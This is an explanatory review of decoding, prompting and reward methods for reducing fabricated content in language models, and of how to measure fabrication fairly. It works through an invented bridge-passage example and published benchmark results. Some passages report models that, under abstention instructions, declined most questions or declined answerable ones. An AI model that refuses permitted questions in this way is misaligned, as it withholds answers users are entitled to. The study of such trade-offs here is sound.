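# Constrained decoding and reward methods for reducing fabricated content in language-model outputs

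## What fabricated content is and where it can be prevented

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their output is fluent whether or not it is right, and it sometimes includes names, dates or findings that have no basis in the user's documents or in fact. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Constrained decoding aims to reduce it by controlling which words a model may or must produce as it writes. Reward methods aim to reduce it earlier, in training, where developers score the model's answers and adjust the model toward the kind that scores well.

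A *fabrication* is a statement in the output that the given source does not support or, if no source was given, a false statement. Usage in the literature varies. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count failures to follow an instruction, such as writing a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. These failures are not fabrications under the definition above because they add no unsupported statement. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, some authors use "fabrication" more narrowly to mean confabulation, which is an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it and that tends to change between attempts.

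### Faithful and factual

An output is *faithful* if the source supports it and *factual* if it is true. The two usually go together, but an output can faithfully repeat a source's error or state a fact that no source contains.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with a case where faithfulness and factuality conflict. Suppose a passage from 2021 names Maria Lund as director of a museum, and Tomas Reyes has since taken over. A user supplies the passage and asks who directs the museum today. "Lund" is faithful to the passage but false. "Reyes" is true, but the passage doesn't support it, so it is a fabrication under the definition above, even though it is the answer the user wanted. If the user instead asks who directs the museum according to the document, "Lund" is correct and "Reyes" is an error. Anyone trying to reduce fabrication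 therefore has to decide which source has authority before choosing a method, because tying the model more tightly to the passage helps with the second question but does harm with the first. For the question about today, it is better to add a current staff list to the prompt, which makes "Reyes" both faithful and factual.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the double standard. In machine translation, hallucination first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation widened the term to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word came to cover false statements. Liu and colleagues argue that every use of the term assumes a reference that determines what counts as true and a "conflict policy" that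 determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. In the museum case, the two questions call for different conflict policies.

Their formal definition differs from the one above in a way that affects error counts. A statement can be unsupported because the source contradicts it, which the literature calls an intrinsic error, or because the source doesn't address it, which is called an extrinsic error. For the second kind, Alansari and Luqman give the example of an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. Liu and colleagues would mark an addition that their reference cannot settle as "unknown" rather than a hallucination. The stricter definition counts it as a fabrication whenever the user has supplied a source. Two evaluations of the same outputs can thus report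 quite different rates, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists such inconsistent definitions among the main obstacles to comparing results.

### A short passage about a bridge

An invented example is enough to make most of the methods concrete:

> The Kestrel Bridge opened on 14 May 1987. Ines Halvorsen designed it. The bridge carries four lanes of traffic.
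>
> Question: When did the Kestrel Bridge open, and who designed it?

In this example, a model is asked when a bridge opened and who designed it, and is given a passage that says it opened on 14 May 1987 and was designed by Ines Halvorsen. The bridge is invented, so answers can only be checked against the passage. A faithful answer gives the date and the designer. "It opened in 1991" is a fabrication because it contradicts the passage. "It opened in 1987 at a cost of £40 million" gets the year right but fabricates the cost, which the passage doesn't mention. Both answers also leave out the designer, but an omission isn't a fabrication because it makes no claim.

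### How a model produces text

A model does not compose an answer in one piece. It works in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the *logit*, and a function called the *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

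where zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. A rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh logits for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on everything written so far. *Decoding* is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such procedures, distinguish it from prompting, which changes the input, and from training, which changes the model.

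Suppose the answer so far reads "The Kestrel Bridge opened in", and only four continuations matter. A real vocabulary is far larger and may split a year into several tokens. The table below gives made-up logits for two prompts, one that contains the passage and one that contains only the question.

| Next token | Logit with passage | Probability | Logit without passage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
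| 1987 | 5.0 | 0.930 | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 0.046 | 2.0 | 0.455 |
| 1986 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 1.5 | 0.276 |
| 1978 | 0.0 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.102 |

*Greedy* decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It produces "1987" with the passage and "1991" without it, and the two sentences are equally fluent.

*Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Even with the passage in the prompt, about seven samples in a hundred would give a wrong year. Several settings adjust the draw. *Temperature* divides every logit by a constant before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "1987" with the passage in the prompt falls from 0.930 to 0.694. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p,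 so the size of the set varies. With p at 0.8, the set contains one year when the passage is present and three when it is absent. Developers accept the randomness because always taking the most probable continuation tends to give repetitive and unnatural text, as Wang and colleagues describe.

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step and returns the finished answer with the highest overall probability. For the second half of the question, suppose that after "The designer was" the token "engineer" has probability 0.6 and "Ines" has 0.4. After "engineer" the probability is spread over many names, the most likely of which has 0.3, whereas after "Ines" the token "Halvorsen" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "engineer" and ends with a continuation of probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds "Ines Halvorsen" at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search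 can still miss the most probable answer, since it discards most partial answers along the way.

All these rules use the model's own probabilities without comparing the text with the passage. Lowering the temperature is a common first response to fabrication, and it reduces errors caused by sampling unlikely tokens. But it cannot correct the error in the example without the passage, where the model's most likely year is wrong.

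How widely the probability is spread can itself be useful information. *Entropy* measures it:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With the passage, the four terms for the years in the table are 0.097, 0.205, 0.100 and 0.046, which sum to about 0.45 bits. Without it, they are 0.432, 0.517, 0.513 and 0.335, or about 1.80 bits. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, 2 bits for four options, when all are equally likely. High entropy where a date or name belongs is a reason for suspicion, but low entropy is weaker evidence of truth than it seems because, as Huang points out, a model can very consistently repeat a widely memorised misconception.

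### Why models fabricate

Models often fabricate content because they lack the relevant fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three confident but wrong expansions: a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They also show theoretically why some errors of this kind can be expected from pretraining, the initial stage, when a model learns to predict the next token, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. In their simplified setting, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, but it should rarely miss a country's capital, which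 appears many times. Models also lack facts that change after training, because their stored knowledge stays fixed.

Sometimes the prompt contains the fact, but the model ignores it. Alansari and Luqman explain that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one, can spread thinly over a long input, giving less relevant text more influence. Moving the relevant passage within the prompt can change the answer. The model's stored knowledge may also conflict with the passage, most obviously when the passage reports something new.

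Training and evaluation that give no credit for "I don't know" also make fabrication worse, because they favour guessing over abstaining. Early errors add to the problem because a wrong token stays in the text and later tokens build on it. For example, after a model writes the wrong year "1991", it may well go on to describe an opening ceremony in 1991.

A wrong year looks the same whichever of these produced it. Huang suggests simple tests for systems that work from documents: supply a verified passage directly, replace it with a plausible false one, and move it within an otherwise identical prompt. If the answer changes from "1991" to "1987" when the verified passage about the bridge is supplied, the system had failed to find that passage. If the answer is right only when the passage sits next to the question, the problem is how the model uses a long prompt. If the system follows a false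 passage as readily as a true one, it responds to its source but cannot judge whether the source is accurate.

### Where one can intervene

According to Huang, the choice of method depends on what evidence would settle the task and when that evidence can still affect the answer. If the passage is missing and the model never learned the bridge's opening date, no decoding rule can recover the date, so the options are to supply the passage or abstain. If the passage is present but the output doesn't reflect it, shifting the token probabilities may be enough. If the right date appears in only some samples, choosing among finished answers can help.

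A developer's options also depend on their access to the model. With *text only*, the developer can send a prompt and read the reply. With access to *logits*, the developer's program can read and alter the scores at every step. With access to *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, the developer can retrain the model and also has access to the logits.

| Point of intervention | On the bridge question | Access needed | Where the cost falls |
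|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add the passage and ask for an answer from it alone | Text only | Writing and testing the prompt; a longer input on every request |
| Allowed tokens | Permit only personal names that occur in the passage | Logits, or a provider's feature for fixing the output format | Building the rule; a check at every token |
| Token probabilities | Raise tokens that the passage makes more likely | Logits | Mainly every request, often a second run of the model at each step |
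| Choice among finished candidates | Sample ten answers and keep the one most of them agree on | Text only to compare answers; token probabilities for some methods | Every request, roughly in proportion to the number of answers |
| Training | Reward answers that the passage supports | Weights | Preparation; little or nothing per request |

The table's division between preparation and running cost is only approximate. A method can leave the weights unchanged and still need labelled examples, for instance to decide how much ten answers must agree before the system gives one. Of the 44 core methods in Huang's review, 12 need this sort of calibration and 32 use existing components directly. Training, by contrast, costs a lot at the start, but a developer can spread that cost over every later request. A team that answers millions of questions a month may therefore reasonably choose a different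 method from one that answers a few hundred, even if both methods work equally well.

Fabricated content can also be reduced by checking and revising a finished draft in a second pass, which requires access only to the text. Another method, activation steering, edits the intermediate values that a model computes before its logits. It requires access to the running model's internals and has a large literature of its own.

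In practice, the choice of method often depends first on what access the model's provider allows. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, the working-out a model does before it answers. (Log-probabilities, or logprobs, are the logarithms of the token probabilities.) Developers cannot switch off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that guide, though they can on some of the smaller models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and the service rejects requests that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Google's direction is less clear. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) introduced a feature that returns the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives.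 But J_Kvt reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the newer models returned none while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic still offer structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format the developer specifies. Anthropic does not offer the feature on these two models to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. A developer using GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can therefore write prompts, set a format and compare finished answers. Shifting the token probabilities toward the bridge passage requires a model the developer can run directly.

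## How to measure fabrication fairly

A developer should build the test before trying any method, because it is easy to reduce fabrication without making a system more useful. A system that replies "I don't know" to every question never fabricates, and one that offers a single safe fact in place of a full answer rarely does. A fair test has to measure the useful information a system leaves out as well as the errors it avoids.

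### Building the test

The test needs both questions that the source answers and questions that it doesn't. The bridge passage answers "When did the Kestrel Bridge open?" but not "How much did the Kestrel Bridge cost?", so the right response to the second question is to abstain. A test with only answerable questions cannot show whether the system abstains when the answer is missing, and the best strategy on a test with only unanswerable questions is to refuse everything. The wording of a question also shouldn't reveal whether it is answerable. A simple way to ensure this is to ask each question twice, once with the whole passage and once after deleting the sentence that contains the answer.

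The false passages that Huang recommends for diagnosing errors belong in the test too, such as a copy of the bridge passage with the year changed to 1991. The developer has to decide in advance whether the passage has authority, and therefore whether "1991" counts as correct. Some researchers create false passages by swapping one name for another, and others write a coherent false account. Models accept the coherent account very readily when it is the only outside evidence they have, so results from one kind of passage may not apply to the other.

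Every system should receive the same passages in the same order. If a search step normally finds them, the developer can run it once and save the results. If the search step is itself under test, Huang asks for a shared document collection, separate scores for finding the evidence and for answering from it, and a count of searches and model calls. Without separate scores, nobody can tell whether a system improved by finding a missing passage or by making better use of one it already had.

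The baseline and the new method should also run on the same copy of the model. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), compared 103 hosted versions of open-weight models with copies it ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions scored significantly lower. Hosting companies sometimes compress a model's weights or cap the length of its answers to save money. A developer who uses a different host for each method may be measuring the difference between the hosts.

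Most methods have settings, such as how many of ten sampled answers must agree before the system gives one. The developer should choose these settings on one set of items and keep a second set, drawn from different documents, for the final comparison. Choosing them on the final set makes the method look better than it is, even when the settings make no difference. Suppose twenty settings all have a true error rate of 30 per cent and chance affects each measurement independently. On 200 items, the lowest of the twenty measured rates will typically be about 24 per cent.

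Three baselines are easy to run. The first is a plain prompt with the passage and the question. The second adds an instruction that permits abstention, such as "If the passage does not give the answer, reply 'not stated'." The third uses chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. If a new method beats the plain prompt but not the abstention prompt, adding one sentence to the plain prompt would have worked at least as well. This report therefore presents the baseline results first, in the next section.

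### Coverage and error

Suppose a developer submits N questions, the system answers A of them, and E of those answers are wrong. Two ratios describe the result, and their product gives a third:

Coverage: C = A / N

Error among answered items: e = E / A

Errors per submitted item: E / N = C × e

The share of submitted items that get a correct answer is C × (1 − e), where C is the share of items the system answers and e is the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, suppose two systems each receive the same 100 answerable questions. System A answers all of them and gets 30 per cent wrong, which leaves 70 correct answers. System B answers 60 per cent and gets 20 per cent of those wrong, which leaves 48.

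| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Error among answered items | 30% | 20% |
| Errors per submitted item | 30% | 12% |
| Correct answers per submitted item | 70% | 48% |

A report could truthfully say that system B cuts errors by 60 per cent, from 30 to 12, but it should also say that correct answers fall from 70 to 48.

Skipping questions at random would produce some of this improvement. If system A skipped 40 random questions, it would answer 60 and get about 18 wrong, while system B gets 12 wrong. So of the 18 errors that separate the two systems, answering fewer questions accounts for 12, and only the other 6 reflect skill in choosing which questions to answer.

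Which system is better depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error loses k points, system A scores 70 − 30k and system B scores 48 − 12k. System B therefore scores higher when k exceeds 22/18, or about 1.2. k might well be below that threshold for a brainstorming tool, but it is presumably far higher for a tool that summarises drug interactions, where system B is the obvious choice.

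Many systems let the developer set how confident the model must be before it answers. If two such systems are compared at their default settings, one may make fewer errors only because its setting is more cautious. It is fairer to adjust both on the tuning set until they answer about the same share of questions, and then compare their errors. It is better still to plot the error rate among answered questions against coverage (the share of questions answered) across all settings, since one method may have the lower error rate at 90 per cent coverage and the other at 50.

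The developer should also report coverage separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, a system with 50 per cent coverage might have answered only the answerable questions or only the unanswerable ones.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a summary can't simply be right or wrong, because it makes many statements. Suppose the system answers the bridge question like this: "The Kestrel Bridge opened on 14 May 1987. It was designed by Ines Halvorsen, a Norwegian engineer, and cost £40 million." A scorer works through it in three steps:

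1. Extract the claims. This answer makes five: the bridge opened on 14 May 1987; Halvorsen designed it; Halvorsen is Norwegian; Halvorsen is an engineer; the bridge cost £40 million.
2. Find the evidence for each claim. Here it is the passage. For an answer without a source, the scorer has to search an encyclopedia or the web.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The passage supports the date and the designer. It does not mention Halvorsen's nationality or the cost, and it never calls her an engineer, though some judges would let that pass because she designed a bridge.

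*Factual precision* is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, here 2/5, or 40 per cent. A lenient judge who accepts "engineer" would raise it to 60 per cent, so judges need instructions on how to handle such cases before scoring starts.

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 as FActScore. They asked models for biographies, split each one into short statements containing one fact each, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. FActScore is the average precision over the biographies a model writes. It excludes requests the model declines, so readers also need the coverage figure. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version whose overall scores came within two percentage points of human scores. This supports using it to rank models, but errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so the automatic version may still misjudge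 individual claims.

VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer published in 2024, adapts the procedure to a wider range of answers. It extracts only verifiable claims, because much ordinary writing includes advice, opinions and hypotheticals that no evidence could confirm, and splitting these into "facts" gives the judge meaningless items. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so that "she designed it" becomes "Ines Halvorsen designed the Kestrel Bridge", and then searches the web for evidence.

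Precision alone rewards brevity. The answer "It opened in 1987" makes one claim, which the passage supports, so its precision is 100 per cent even though it omits the designer. The number of supported claims, one, exposes the problem. VeriScore builds that number into the score. It sets a target number of claims, K, equal to the median number found in answers of that type, and defines recall as supported claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

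F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K at 4, the one-claim answer has precision 1 and recall 0.25, for a combined score of 0.40. The five-claim answer with three fabrications has precision 0.40 and recall 0.50, for a score of 0.44. An answer that states only the date and the designer has precision 1 and recall 0.50, for a score of 0.67. The ranking of the first two depends heavily on K, and someone who wants no fabrications at all would prefer the one-claim answer. Publishing precision and the number of supported claims alongside the combined score is safer, particularly when developers train a model with VeriScore as a reward.

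Huang notes a related problem with conformal factuality, a method that removes doubtful claims from a draft or makes them vaguer until the answer meets a chosen error limit. An answer can meet that limit and still tell the reader little, as with "The bridge opened in the twentieth century."

The extraction step can distort scores too. A model that pads its answer with trivial true statements, such as "The Kestrel Bridge is a bridge", raises both its precision and its count of supported claims. The scorer can reduce this padding by removing duplicates and claims that only restate the question. At the evidence step, the scorer should save web results, since they change from week to week, and should count five pages that copy one article as one source.

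### Entailment scorers and errors by the judge

Checking each claim with a large model is slow, and *entailment* scorers are faster. A source entails a statement if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the statement. HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model from the company Vectara, is a small model trained to score entailment. It takes a source and a piece of output and returns a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean that the source supports the output. Users often treat anything below 0.5 as a fabrication. For the bridge passage, a good scorer would give "The bridge opened in 1987" a number near 1 and "The bridge cost £40 million" a number near 0.

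HHEM measures only faithfulness to the source, so an output that repeats a wrong year from the passage should score well, and one that corrects the year should score badly. Copying a sentence from the source also earns a nearly perfect score, whether or not it answers the question. One invented detail in a ten-sentence summary may barely change a score computed for the whole summary, so it helps to score each sentence separately and report how many fall below the threshold.

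Every judge makes mistakes, whether it is a small scorer, a large model or a person. Let r be the true share of claims that are fabricated, s the share of fabrications that the judge catches and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

A judge that catches 80 per cent of fabrications (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of supported claims (f = 0.1) will understate a method's gain. If the method reduces the true fabrication rate from 30 to 20 per cent, the measured rate falls from 31 to 24 per cent, a gain of 7 points instead of 10. In general, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by s − f, here 0.7. With good estimates of s and f, the developer can recover the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by s − f. For the original rate, this gives (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30, or 30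 per cent.

This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, which may not be true. Suppose a method leaves the true fabrication rate at 30 per cent but produces output that reuses more phrases from the source. Fabrications then look more plausible, and the judge catches only 60 per cent of them. The measured rate drops from 31 to 25 per cent solely because the judge misses more fabrications.

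To detect this, people should label a sample of outputs from each system without knowing which system wrote them, and estimate s and f separately for each system. The sample should include claims that the judge accepted, so that it can reveal fabrications the judge missed. The developer should also avoid grading a system with the judge that chose its answers or supplied its training reward, because a method that exploits that judge's errors will score best.

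### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best-known current figures for fabrication without a source come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. The company wanted to discourage guessing, so the net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100.

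It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which readers easily misunderstand. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the definition is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining or answering in part, when it fails to answer correctly. In the earlier example, system A gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and never abstains, so its hallucination rate is 30/30, or 100 per cent. System B has 12 errors and 40 abstentions, so its rate is 12/52, or 23 per cent. However, system A has the higher net score, 40 to 36.

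The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that 58 per cent of answers were correct and the hallucination rate was 11 per cent. The model therefore got 0.11 × 42, or about 5 per cent, of all questions wrong. The table lists these published scores alongside figures calculated in the same way, which are marked "about".

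| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones per hundred questions. A user who can easily check answers may prefer Fable 5.1, but otherwise Argon is the better choice.

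In the newest results, dated 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave hallucination rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2. Its hallucination rate was higher than the 50 per cent of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model does not necessarily make more mistakes. For example, if correct answers had risen from 60 to 68 per cent at the same time, the share of all questions answered wrongly would have fallen from 20 to 19 per cent.

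A very low rate can be just as misleading, because a model that abstained on every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the lowest rate on the older version of the test was 1 per cent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's rate on the older test was 51 per cent, against 92 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while correct answers rose by 4 points. These results are much better evidence of progress, because blanket caution would have lowered the number of correct answers.

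Different organisations can report very different "hallucination rates" for the same model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither number is comparable with the model's 51 per cent on AA-Omniscience.

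Scores from the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not comparable either. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result. Even so, the top net score has risen from 4.8 at launch in November 2025 to 54. Leaked questions do not seem to explain the rise, because scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

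AA-Omniscience cannot replace a developer's own test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its 3,000 questions must be answered without search or other tools, so it measures what a model remembers and whether it abstains when it doesn't remember. A model could do well on it and still misread the bridge passage. The company's Harvey LAB-AA benchmark of legal tasks is closer to work from documents. Its current version checks each piece of work against the task's source files and gives no credit for work with a material fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. It also uses three judges instead of the earlier version's one, which reduces the effect of one judge's random errors but not of errors all three share.

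### Sample size and paired comparison

A measured error rate depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. For a true rate p and n independent items, the 95 per cent margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A rate of 30 per cent on 200 items has a margin of about 6 points, so the result is compatible with anything from 24 to 36 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For error among answered items, the sample size is only the number answered. If system B answers 120 of 200 questions and gets 20 per cent wrong, its margin is about 7 points. The same applies to AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol each failed to answer about 1,000 of the 3,000 questions correctly, chance alone could produce a gap roughly as large as the 4 points between their rates.

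Suppose a new method reduces the error rate from 30 to 24 per cent. If the developer tests it and the baseline on separate sets of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is almost 9 points, so the 6-point gain could easily be luck. Testing both on the same 200 questions is usually much more informative, because neither gets an easier set. The comparison then depends on the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

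In this example, the baseline gets 60 questions wrong and the method gets 48 wrong. The method might have corrected 16 answers and spoiled 4 that were right. If it had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 time in 80, and the margin of error on the 6-point gain is about 4 points. But the method would get the same totals if it corrected 40 answers and spoiled 28. The margin would then be about 8 points, too wide to rule out chance, and the method would be changing many answers for little net benefit. A report should therefore give the number of answers corrected and the number spoiled.

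Detecting a small gain requires a large test. Huang cites an experiment on systems that answer from retrieved text. Labelling each passage with its origin raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. The overall gain was 0.6 points. If two systems disagreed on 5 per cent of items, a paired test would need about 5,300 items for a gain of that size to exceed the margin of error.

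Claims from the same answer are not independent. If a model confuses Ines Halvorsen with another designer, every later sentence about her career may be wrong, so 200 answers with 20 claims each provide much less information than 4,000 claims from separate questions. The usual remedy is the *bootstrap*, which draws 200 answers at random with replacement, keeps all the claims in each, and recomputes the score. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the score varies.

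When decoding involves sampling, the same question can also get different answers from one run to the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation. When Artificial Analysis tested hosted models on a long-document task, it raised the number of runs per question from 10 to 25, and the average margin of error fell from 4.7 to 2.6 points. The extra runs alone would have narrowed it to about 3.0. The company also corrected two answer keys and updated its automatic grader, which may account for the rest. More runs don't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions, because a hundred runs on the bridge question still test only one passage.

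### Comparing systems at equal cost

If a method samples ten answers and keeps one, while the baseline samples only one, the comparison mixes the effect of the selection rule with the effect of using ten times as much compute. The baseline should get the same amount of compute, perhaps by sampling ten answers and taking a majority vote, or by reasoning for longer before a single answer. Huang makes the same point about decoders that can go back and rewrite earlier words, and asks for comparisons with matched tokens or matched latency (the time a user waits).

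The result of a comparison can reverse depending on whether the models are given equal tokens, money or time. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 4 Carbon across its full set of benchmarks. Neon used about 15 per cent more output tokens per task but cost about 17 per cent less and finished in about 40 per cent less time, because Google charges less per token for it and runs it faster. A limit on tokens would therefore favour Carbon, while a limit on money or time would favour Neon.

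Token counts can also understate computation. Some methods that shift word probabilities run the model twice for every token, so their output is no longer than the baseline's but takes up to twice the computation. Others call a judge or a search engine. The total should include those calls and the hidden reasoning tokens that many providers charge for. A developer should record tokens, model calls and latency for every system, and list any labelled examples used for tuning separately, as a one-time requirement.

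Systems' costs often can't be matched exactly, because each system must take a whole number of samples. Evaluators can instead run each system at several budgets, such as one, five and ten samples, and plot errors per submitted item against cost, with coverage shown alongside. If the baseline's curve passes below the new method's point, the baseline makes fewer errors at the same cost.

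## What prompting and chain-of-thought achieve on their own

A decoding or training method is worth its extra cost only if it does better than a well-written prompt.

### Prompts that tie the answer to a source

Suppose the developer supplies the bridge passage and asks, "When did the Kestrel Bridge open, and how much did it cost?" The passage gives the date but not the cost, so a good answer gives the date and says that the cost is missing. The table lists five ways to ask for such an answer.

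| Prompt | Sample wording | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | "Answer from the passage alone. Do not use anything else you know." | The model still invents a cost, because it has no other instruction |
| Permission to abstain | "If the passage does not give part of the answer, write 'not stated' for that part." | The model writes "not stated" for the date as well |
| Quote first | "For each part, first copy the sentence that answers it, word for word. Then answer." | The model misses a sentence and leaves out a fact |
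| Step by step | "Work through the question step by step, then give the answer on its own line." | The model invents an intermediate step |
| Draft, then check | "Draft an answer. Then write one question to test each claim in it." Separate requests follow. | The model repeats its mistake when it checks |

The source-only prompt depends on having a good passage, and supplying one can improve accuracy substantially. Huang cites an experiment in which adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on questions that involved changing facts or false premises. Increasing the evidence from one piece to five added 9.2 points, but going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0.

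Allowing a model to abstain can reduce fabrication on questions the passage doesn't answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three older OpenAI models fabricated on 30 to 50 per cent of items when given a plain prompt. An instruction to abstain cut this to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and to 6 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose remaining errors came mostly from items with conflicting evidence. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered.

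The exact wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) told models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80 per cent of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. It was more useful with other models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered from memory, it reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from more than 90 per cent to 30 per cent. When the model is given a passage, "if the passage does not give the answer" is probably a safer condition than "unless you are sure", because the model can check it against the text.

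A longer instruction can work too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary details. A system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every request) describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate didn't fall significantly. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

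Declining an entire long-form request also discards the parts the model could have answered correctly. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods that teach abstention with the original models on five long-form benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the average VeriScore, which combines precision and recall, fell from 65.6 to 30.2 after abstention training. The study tested training rather than prompting, but a prompt that permits only a full answer or a refusal invites the same loss. The sample wording in the table therefore asks the model to mark individual parts "not stated".

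The main argument for quoting first is that it makes the answer easier to check. A program can catch invented quotations with almost no computation by checking that the quoted words occur in the passage, but it can't confirm that the quotation supports the answer. For example, a model might copy "The bridge carries four lanes of traffic" and then state a cost. Huang points out the opposite risk, that a fact can't enter the answer if the model fails to select the sentence containing it.

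### Drafting an answer and then checking it

Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a structured version of draft-then-check. It has four stages, as *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes. On the bridge question they might go like this:

1. The model drafts an answer: "The Kestrel Bridge opened on 14 May 1987 and cost £40 million."
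2. It writes a question to test each claim: "When did the Kestrel Bridge open?" and "How much did the Kestrel Bridge cost?"
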